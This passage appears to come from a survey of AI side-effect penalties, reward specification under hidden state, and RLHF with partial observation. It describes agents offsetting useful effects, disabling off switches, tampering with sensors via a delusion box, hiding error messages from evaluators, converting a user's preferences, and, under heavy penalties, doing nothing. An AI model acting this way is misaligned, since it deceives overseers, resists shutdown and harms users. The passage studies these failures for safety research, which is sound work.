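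A second baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi, so the agent receives no penalty for letting that happen. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own useful effect so that the world matches the baseline again.

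*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, in the same step as it collects the reward, and has no reason to put it back.

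This baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step, so the agent receives no penalty. Adding *inaction rollouts* fixes this. The agent predicts how the world would develop from the actual state and from the baseline state if it did nothing more in either case, and compares the two futures. This requires a model of how the world changes by itself.

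Turner and colleagues give an example in which a one-step comparison is far too lenient. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its penalty depends on how much its future running time changes. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next. Comparing this with being shut down gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 with their value of 0.996.

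### Measuring the deviation

The designer also has to choose the measure d. One option is *unreachability*, or how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum once the baseline can't be reached, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing d.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

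R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere in between if the journey takes time. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The rescued vase shows how this works. Suppose the world has only three states, in which the vase is on the belt, off the belt or broken. A vase on the belt breaks at the next step unless the agent lifts it off. The agent can put a vase back on the belt in one step, so it can break a rescued vase in two. With γ = 0.99, the reachabilities are:

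| | Vase on the belt | Vase off the belt | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the actual state (vase off the belt) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9801 |
| From the baseline (vase broken) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column shows a loss, so the deviation is (1 − 0.9801)/3, or about 0.0066. Absurdly, the agent is penalized because a broken vase is now two steps away. The penalty is tiny, but with the baseline of inaction since the start, it applies at every step while the vase is intact. If the agent puts the vase back, the penalty falls to 0.0033β for one step and then to zero. The agent has already collected its reward, so it does better by letting the vase break, however small β is.

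If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter. The penalty is then zero and there is nothing to offset.

With stepwise inaction, the agent receives a penalty of 0.0066β once, when it lifts the vase. Putting the vase back would add another 0.0033β without rollouts. With rollouts that use the same discount for future steps, putting it back would add about 0.66β, because the predicted future would then contain a broken vase that the agent can't repair.

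*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of M reward functions, each standing for something the agent might be asked to do:

d_AU(s; b) = (1/M) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s)|

Vᵣ(s) is the largest discounted total of reward r that the agent could collect starting from s. If the only reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step with an intact vase, Vᵣ is 100 if the vase was rescued and 0 if it broke, so the deviation is 100.

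The reward functions don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues argue that damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as spilt paint does with every goal that needs a clean floor. In their small simulated worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make an agent avoid side effects.

The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent penalized only for losses has no reason to accept being shut down, because disabling its off switch increases what it can achieve compared with the baseline and so incurs no penalty. The drawback of penalizing gains is that the agent is also penalized for improvements, such as rescuing the vase.

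### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures on *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. They used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one in which the agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 means the behaviour the test was designed to catch.

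| Test and measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability or attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase: relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Vase: relative reachability, γ = 1, losses only | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Box: relative reachability or attainable utility | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
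| Box: unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unreachability fails the box test because both routes make it impossible to restore the starting state, so both incur the maximum penalty. With the starting-state baseline, it passes the sushi test because the starting state is likewise unreachable whatever the agent does, so saving the sushi doesn't lower the penalty.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test, 0.98 on the vase test and 0 on the box test. So only the box test shows much benefit from a penalty, while the other two mostly show which penalties create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each case by looking at the score, which the agent could not see. A designer who doesn't know in advance which side effects to look for couldn't choose β this way.

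Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five tests. Attainable utility with stepwise inaction and rollouts passed all of them, and each simpler version failed at least one. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was already moving towards a person. With inaction since the start as the baseline, it put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled its off switch.

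### When doing nothing causes a crash

Doing nothing is harmless in these gridworlds, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Suppose an agent takes a bend so fast that a passenger's coffee spills. In the stepwise baseline, the car crashes and the coffee spills anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

The problem is worse if gains count as well as losses, because staying on the road is then a large deviation from the crash that would follow from doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline may rate taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive action.

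Using inaction since the start as the baseline doesn't necessarily help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the car may already be moving when the agent takes over from a human driver. Rollouts have a similar flaw, since they assume the agent does nothing after its next action. An agent considering a jump would have to predict the result of jumping without preparing to land. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest predicting what the agent would actually do afterwards.

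A designer could replace the no-op with a safe default, such as following the road. But Krakovna and colleagues say this default is hard to define without referring to the task, and the method was meant to make task-specific rules unnecessary.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues defend the baseline differently, arguing that it is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. On this view, a bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This argument works well for the sushi, which the diner would have eaten if there had been no agent, but poorly for the car, which would crash only because the agent was driving and then stopped.

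### When every action changes everything

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, identify a more basic difficulty. Everything an AI does or doesn't do changes the whole future, if only by rearranging particles. In chaotic systems such as the weather, these changes grow large. A penalty on every change would therefore apply to every action.

They therefore compare probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. They describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

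R = max |Pr(v | AI on) − Pr(v | AI off)|

where the maximum is over all possible combinations v of values for these variables.

In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, which is part of why they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but nobody could have predicted that it would. If Alice's chance of winning was 50% with or without the AI, the penalty is zero.

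This answer holds only if the AI can't predict such effects. If it could predict that apricots would elect Alice and biscuits would elect Bob, choosing apricots over biscuits would raise Alice's chance of winning from 0% to 100%. Lindner and colleagues argue that more capable agents will therefore have a stronger incentive to do nothing. Using coarse variables helps only partly, because small causes can also have large effects on coarse variables such as next month's weather.

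They conclude that in a world this sensitive, the weight may have no satisfactory value. With a high weight, the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm, because it doesn't distinguish harm from ordinary chaotic change. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range between doing nothing and acting dangerously may be very narrow. A designer might lower the weight a million times without any effect, then skip the safe range in a single step. There may even be no safe range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the development of later AI systems.

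One option is to penalise harmful changes more than harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Correcting this requires information about which substances are harmful, so the designer has to specify much of what the penalty was meant to let them leave out.

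### A distribution instead of a single state

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife compares probabilities in a constantly changing world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns, and it may disrupt others while doing so. Some levels contain *spawners*, which produce new living cells at random.

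To measure side effects, they run each level with and without the agent and calculate how often each cell is alive over 1,000 successive states from the end of each run. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two results, which is the least work it would take to turn one into the other by moving living cells. If the agent disturbs a chaotic pattern that soon grows back, its score hardly changes, but permanently destroying a fragile pattern counts in full. The measure isn't exact, since even two runs without the agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells.

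Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only to score agents, since it requires a full simulation. In training, they used a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On levels with spawners, this led agents to interfere by destroying the spawners before they could produce new cells. With large penalties, agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. When the only task was to reach an exit, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them safer.

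Comparing distributions of outcomes can also miss harm. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the visitor alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. Suppose the agent instead always blocks the visitor but breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase breaks exactly as often as it would without the agent, so comparing how often it breaks shows no side effect.

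Detecting this would require comparing each case with what would have happened in that same case if the system had done nothing. A simulator can make this comparison by reusing the random numbers that determine what the visitor does. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. The comparison would also bring back the problem of chaos, because a single alternative history can differ from the actual one in many trivial ways.

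### When an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline prevents all offsetting, but some offsetting is useful. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close it.

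Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the baseline of inaction since the start, in which the door is closed and the vase intact. They also replace the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. For each future task i, the agent earns

E[γ^max(n, n′)]

where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from the actual state, and n′ is the number it would need from the baseline. The agent earns nothing extra for being able to complete a task faster than it could from the baseline. It also earns nothing for a task that would be impossible from the baseline, such as one that needs sushi the diner would already have eaten.

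This also gives a formal definition of interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it has no task, it could earn more reward by departing from the baseline policy than by following it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their reward creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn more than γ^n′ for a task, and the agent earns that amount by following the baseline policy.

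In the sushi test, an agent that earned rewards for future tasks without a baseline interfered in every episode. Adding the baseline eliminated the interference. When a small neural network replaced exact calculation, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The neural network version avoided side effects less reliably, averaging about one per episode in a puzzle with three boxes.

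The same baseline allows the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to change the task reward, so that the agent earns it at every step with the vase intact instead of once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete.
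- Many tasks have no final state for which the designer could keep paying.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to distinguish the consequences of completing a task from the agent's other effects, so that the agent could undo only the other effects. The vase survives because the agent completed the rescue, while the open door was only a means of getting to the shop. This method requires a causal diagram, and they leave open how to apply it to tasks without a definite goal.

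Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the harm from undoing a change can depend on how long ago the change was made. Closing a door a minute after opening it is usually harmless, but undoing a change from years ago can do serious damage, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

### When people rely on the agent

The same consideration applies to doing nothing. Suppose the mail robot has delivered letters for five years and its user no longer visits the mailroom. "Doing nothing" could now mean at least three things:

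| Baseline | What happens to today's letter |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever installed the robot | The user collects it |
| The robot stops today | It lies unread in the mailbox |
| The robot carries on as usual | The robot delivers it |

When the robot was new, the first two baselines were the same, because the user still collected the mail. They began to differ when the user came to depend on the robot. A no-op is still easy to define in the model, but it is no longer neutral. Choosing between these baselines requires a judgment about what the user is entitled to expect from the robot, which measurement can't settle.

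The choice also matters when the robot has made no promises. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a gridworld in which a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The agent's task was to reach a goal, and in the basic version the vat stood on the shortest route, so an agent with no penalty accidentally freed the person 98.7% of the time. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty for side effects, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. They then added a reward based on an estimate of the situation from the person's point of view, and the rate rose to 99.8%.

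### Side effects of language-model agents

These gridworld agents are now mainly of historical interest. The basic formula is still used in work such as Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which penalises a language-model agent's actions according to how much a group of overseers' scores for them differ from their scores for deferring or doing nothing. But many safeguards for today's agents work in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block actions that would be hard to reverse, and labels that mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive" but are only advisory.

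A test from October 2026 replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specify which changes the user has authorised. A program then checks the log of the agent's actions and counts every other change as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping:

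side effects = changes made − changes authorised

For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage, the agent may send the reply but is not allowed to comment on the internal ticket about the same outage. If a request is ambiguous, the agent is not authorised to change anything until it has asked what the user meant.

Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs counted as meeting the user's goal. The second figure includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to check, so the program counts them as successful whatever the agent does. On the unambiguous tasks alone, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous tasks, models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an explicit instruction to ask.

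The models differed much more in their side effects than in their success:

| | Goal met | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

A list of permissions avoids several problems with baselines. Because the program checks only the agent's own actions, a new email from someone else never counts against the agent, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it. Undoing an unauthorised change doesn't remove it from the log. The list errs towards flagging too much, because any action that nobody has listed counts as a violation, whereas the safety-condition guard for databases allowed every hazard that nobody had listed.

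But someone has to write the list for each task, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. The test also measures only whether the agent had permission, not whether it did harm. An agent can pass it by sending an authorised email that has terrible consequences, or by doing nothing in an emergency.

The list can also become outdated if the world changes while the agent is working. For example, a user may authorise an agent to move a meeting that a colleague then cancels. *Task Success Is Not Enough* doesn't test this, because it replays only the agent's own changes from a fixed starting state. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) varies the surrounding world, but it measures task completion, not side effects. It gives 16 models the same simulated tasks with and without hazards such as instructions from someone other than the user. The hazards lowered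 the success rate by 38.2 percentage points. Of the 13 models given four attempts at each task, 12 did worse on their best of four attempts with all the hazards combined than on a single attempt without them.

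## Setting goals for a world that changes unseen

A list of permissions limits what an agent may change, but the agent also needs a goal. Setting one is hard when the world changes out of sight, for three reasons:

1. Designers care about the state of the world, including parts that nobody can see.
2. That state also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent.
3. Designers can calculate a reward only from what someone or something observes.

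An agent's reward can rise when nothing has improved, and it can fall through no fault of the agent. Suppose a robot waters a bed of plants that also gets rain, and earns a reward of 1 for each day a sensor reads "moist". A splash on the sensor can raise the reward while the roots stay dry, and a heatwave can lower it even if the robot waters as much as it can.

Each premise has exceptions. The first fails when someone asks for a film, because they care about what appears on the screen. The second fails in a chess puzzle, where nothing moves by itself. But a bad sensor can mislead designers even in a world that only the agent changes, so the second premise matters mainly for assigning credit and blame. The third fails in a simulator, where designers can read the true state. In the real world, they can send someone to dig up the soil, but this only gives them a better observation.

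The conclusion is also only about what *can* happen. A good sensor keeps the gap small. Luck averages out over many days if its effect on the reward is the same whatever the agent does, but not when the agent can influence how the weather affects the reward.

### Reach, keep or improve

Designers can define a goal over observations (the sensor reads "moist"), over states (the soil is moist) or over histories (no plant goes dry for more than three days). They can turn this last goal into a goal over states by adding a count of dry days to the state.

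Even if everyone can see the soil, there are several ways to reward the robot for keeping it moist. Suppose the soil is moist on any day when it rains or the robot waters it. Over ten days, it rains on the first day and three others.

| Goal | Reward | Robot does nothing | Robot waters on the six dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a state | 1, the first time the soil is moist | 1 | 1 |
| Keep a state | 1 for every moist day | 4 | 10 |
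| Improve on what would have happened | Moist days, minus the moist days there would have been without the robot | 0 | 6 |

With the first goal, rain on day one gives the robot its whole reward. After that, the robot has no reason to water the plants or to prevent anything that might kill them.

With the second, rain accounts for 4 of the 10 points, and the robot has a reason to prevent anything that dries the soil, including a gardener digging up the bed. If the designers ask for an exact level of moisture, the robot also has a reason to keep the rain off. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, found similar behaviour in a simulated room with a toy train running along a track. When they penalised an agent for any departure from the state it first saw, the agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same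 place.

The third goal gives the robot no credit for rain, so the score measures the robot's contribution more fairly. But as with the phone mast, subtracting something the agent can't affect doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the robot still has the same reason to stop the gardener.

If the robot can influence the comparison, its incentives change. If the designers use a rain gauge to estimate what would have happened without the robot, the robot gains by covering the gauge. If they use a stepwise baseline (what would have happened had the robot done nothing *that day*) without inaction rollouts, the robot gains by building a roof over the bed in dry weather. The roof keeps every later shower off the plants, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for watering them itself.

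### Goals about what the agent cannot see

If the robot can't see the soil and its reward depends on the sensor's reading, it may get more reward by tampering with the sensor than by watering. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d, and receives d(o) instead of the true observation o. For the plant robot, the box could be a wet cloth over the sensor.

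Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it can earn without the box if the box exists. Using the box earns at least P on average. Not using it earns at most rP + (1 − P), since the agent might earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

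P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, and an agent that finds the box by exploring can become more certain than that.

Ring and Orseau make a similar argument for agents that try to reach a goal defined by their observations. They extend it to agents that try to predict their observations, because the box's output is easy to predict. They argue that an agent seeking new knowledge would not consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also depend on the agent planning ahead for the highest observed reward. A robot that learned to water plants by trial and error without ever coming across the cloth may have no tendency to use it.

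Hibbard's remedy is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world. The agent first finds the most probable model q₀ for its history h of actions and observations, and then averages the utility over the hidden histories z that the model allows:

q₀ = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q)

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

Here ρ(q) is the prior probability of model q, and the sum runs over z. If the model is right, the wet cloth causes the "moist" reading in it, so covering the sensor doesn't raise the utility. Hibbard compares this to an owner caring about dogs that are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and would avoid any delusion that made this belief unreliable.

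Random change in the environment can give such an agent a reason to keep observing. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 when it predicts the next value, but it can overwrite its own readings. It is right 87.5% of the time if it observes the variable, because it knows three values in every four and guesses the other, compared with 50% if it overwrites the readings. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned the model would gain nothing from observing further.

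Both of Hibbard's examples reward the agent for matching a variable it can't influence, which makes information valuable in itself. But the plant robot is rewarded when the soil is moist, so checking the soil is useful only if it might change what the robot does. If water were free and harmless, the robot could water every day without ever checking.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind will never delude themselves. The agents also need an accurate model to avoid self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues, however, that an inaccurate model causes serious failures much simpler than self-delusion, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

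A harder objection is that the designers have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. The description may later match nothing in that model, or match the wrong thing. If "soil moisture" matches the sensor reading, the robot again has a reason to use the cloth.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth gives a more general version of this objection in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, and they infer many of these things rather than observe them. An AI meant to help them has to locate the same things in its own model.

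Asking people which outcomes they prefer isn't enough, because they can miss things they care about. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds. One has a genocide in a distant country, which the person doesn't notice in the pictures. They rank the two worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI that relies only on such rankings will optimise people's *estimates* of their values.

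An AI system's model of the world may sometimes contain nothing that matches its goal. For example, a gardener may want the plants to be "happy", while the model used by the robot tending them contains only water, light, nutrients and fungi. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *ontological crisis* for the discovery that a goal uses different concepts from those that fit the real world.

An AI trained on human writing has probably learned what people mean by a healthy plant, which helps, but it has probably also learned the concept of a plant that its owner *would call* healthy. The two concepts agree in almost every example and differ only when the owner is mistaken, so examples labelled by owners can't separate them. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Pointers Problem*, adds that even with a perfect model of how people evaluate their options, an AI would choose options that look good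 to them but may not be good.

### When people judge only what they can see

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead of writing a reward function by hand. People compare pairs of results, and the developers fit a reward function to their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people comparing results see only part of what the AI did.

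Let G(s) be the true total reward for a sequence of states s, and o(s) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B about what happened and judges the sequence by its expected value. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that might have occurred. G_obs measures how good the sequence looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy trained on it can go wrong, compared with the best policy:

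- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the policy by more, and the policy looks better.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but the policy achieves less.

They prove that if the best-looking policy and the best policy differ in both apparent and true value, the best-looking one must show at least one of these faults. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

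In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

Their formulas give these values for two cases. In case A, the second installation works 50% of the time, and an evaluator who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case B, the two probabilities are 10% and 90%. The best option in each column is in bold.

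| After installing the driver, the assistant | A: true value | A: apparent value | B: true value | B: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries, with errors shown | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, a hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values the short log at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 for stopping. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. In case B, the evaluator is too suspicious for hiding errors to work. The assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing.

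An agent may also hide events it did not cause. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which a gardening robot can illustrate. An evaluator can see only whether the robot is busy or idle. Clearing up after a storm counts as −10 because of the damage, and a day of ordinary gardening counts as 1. Two busy days in a row happen only after a storm, when the robot clears up and then gardens, for a total of −9. If the robot is idle on the second day, the true total is −10, but the evaluator sees the same record as when the robot gardens for a day and then has nothing to do. An evaluator who thinks the two explanations equally likely values this record at −4.5. The robot therefore learns to skip useful work because the work would reveal the storm. With different rewards, an agent would give up some reward to reveal good luck.

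### When feedback determines the true reward

Developers who know the evaluator's beliefs exactly can correct for them, but Lang and colleagues prove that the correction may be incomplete. Feedback is equally consistent with every total reward of the form

G + G′ + c

where c is any constant and G′ is any total that some reward function could produce and that the evaluator's beliefs average to zero for everything they might see. The constant makes no difference to which policy is best. The developers can therefore recover the true total, apart from this constant, only if G′ has to be zero.

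In the driver example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so feedback determines only an average of the values of the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with messages suppressed can fit the feedback just as well as the true one.

In a second example, the assistant can accept a penalty to produce a longer log that proves an installation worked, and here feedback does determine the true total. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four settings. The exception was case A above, where the assistant still hid errors. The corrected version chose correctly in case B, but Lang and colleagues attributed this to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

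The correction also requires the developers to know what each evaluator believes. Small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered reward, provided there was no ambiguity to begin with. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and how the environment responds would not need the correction, or even the log.

Experiments with language models support the main concern. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited information or time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full inspections with many partial ones that take less effort, or letting evaluators question the AI about what they can't see. Questioning the AI requires a way to find out what it actually believes, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

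### Reading preferences from what people have kept

People also reveal what they want by what they look after. Shah and colleagues point out that people have already arranged their home to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been avoiding it.

Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the state the robot finds, s₀, and chooses the reward weights w that make this state most likely:

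p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w)

The sum runs over every sequence τ of states and actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that the person tends to choose actions with higher expected reward.

The state of an environment is the strongest evidence of what its owner cares about when it would have changed without anyone's effort. Suppose a robot arrives at a flower bed and finds moist soil. In a dry month, the soil would be moist with probability 0.95 if the owner cared about the flower bed and 0.3 otherwise. If the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the owner caring, the moist soil raises it to 0.76. In a wet month, when the soil would be moist with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, it rises only to 0.52.

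Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small gridworlds. In the one with the toy train, it learned that people wanted the train unbroken but did not care where on the track it was. In another, the train stopped if it went ten steps without a new battery. The agent found the train running and one of the two original batteries gone, and inferred that someone wanted the train to keep running. Its instructions were only to reach a door, but it also put the remaining battery in the train. Agents with a penalty for side effects let the train stop, because using the battery counted as a side effect.

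This method requires the agent to know how the world changes by itself, which it can't learn from a single state. It also misses preferences that nobody has had to act on:

- In one test, the vase was far from the route the person had taken, so the agent inferred no preference about it and broke it. It avoided the vase when it didn't know where the person had started.
- People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is not there because of anything they did, so the algorithm would not infer this preference.

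What the agent infers about people's preferences also depends on how long it assumes they have been acting. If it finds two apples in a basket and thinks someone has had 100 steps to pick them, it concludes that the person doesn't much want apples.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated the state people leave behind as a choice from all the states they could have left. On this view, the state is the same general kind of evidence as a comparison in RLHF. But it is evidence only of what people wanted while they were shaping it, and they may have changed their minds since.

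### When the preferences themselves change

A person's preferences are hidden state that changes by itself and that an AI can influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by adding a variable θ to an MDP. It covers everything about the person that affects their judgements, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

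T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

Adding a hidden variable to the state often solved the problem in earlier examples, but here the designers still have to decide which version of the person should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues find no satisfactory rule for this even when they assume that the designers know every preference and how it changes, so better information wouldn't be enough.

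Two of their examples show why. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
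| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI keeps Derek in a life he dislikes, or stops people changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
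| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged reward | The version the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

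The last objective also requires that no other acceptable policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. Carroll and colleagues proposed this objective themselves, and it permits influence that every version would welcome. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the AI can do nothing in his case.

Existing systems resemble some of the riskier rows. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something close to real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or persuaded them. Retraining on fresh feedback doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob has been converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

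These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to make each objective fail. The examples therefore prove that failures are possible, but not that they are common. People can help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no general theory of how to do it, and this gives Carroll and colleagues some hope that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs too.

The mathematics alone can't identify which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who dreads exercise, starts at a trainer's urging and comes to love it. Measuring the influence is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues define it as how far a person's preferences depart from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. But Bob's friends and the news also change his views, and nobody can observe what he would have believed without the AI.

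## Telling an agent's effects from other changes

Nobody can observe what Bob would have believed without the AI. An overseer who finds an altered file has a similar problem in determining whether the agent altered it, because a dozen people and several other programs have also been working in the same folder as the agent.

### Three meanings of "the agent did it"

An overseer who says that the agent did it could mean any of these:

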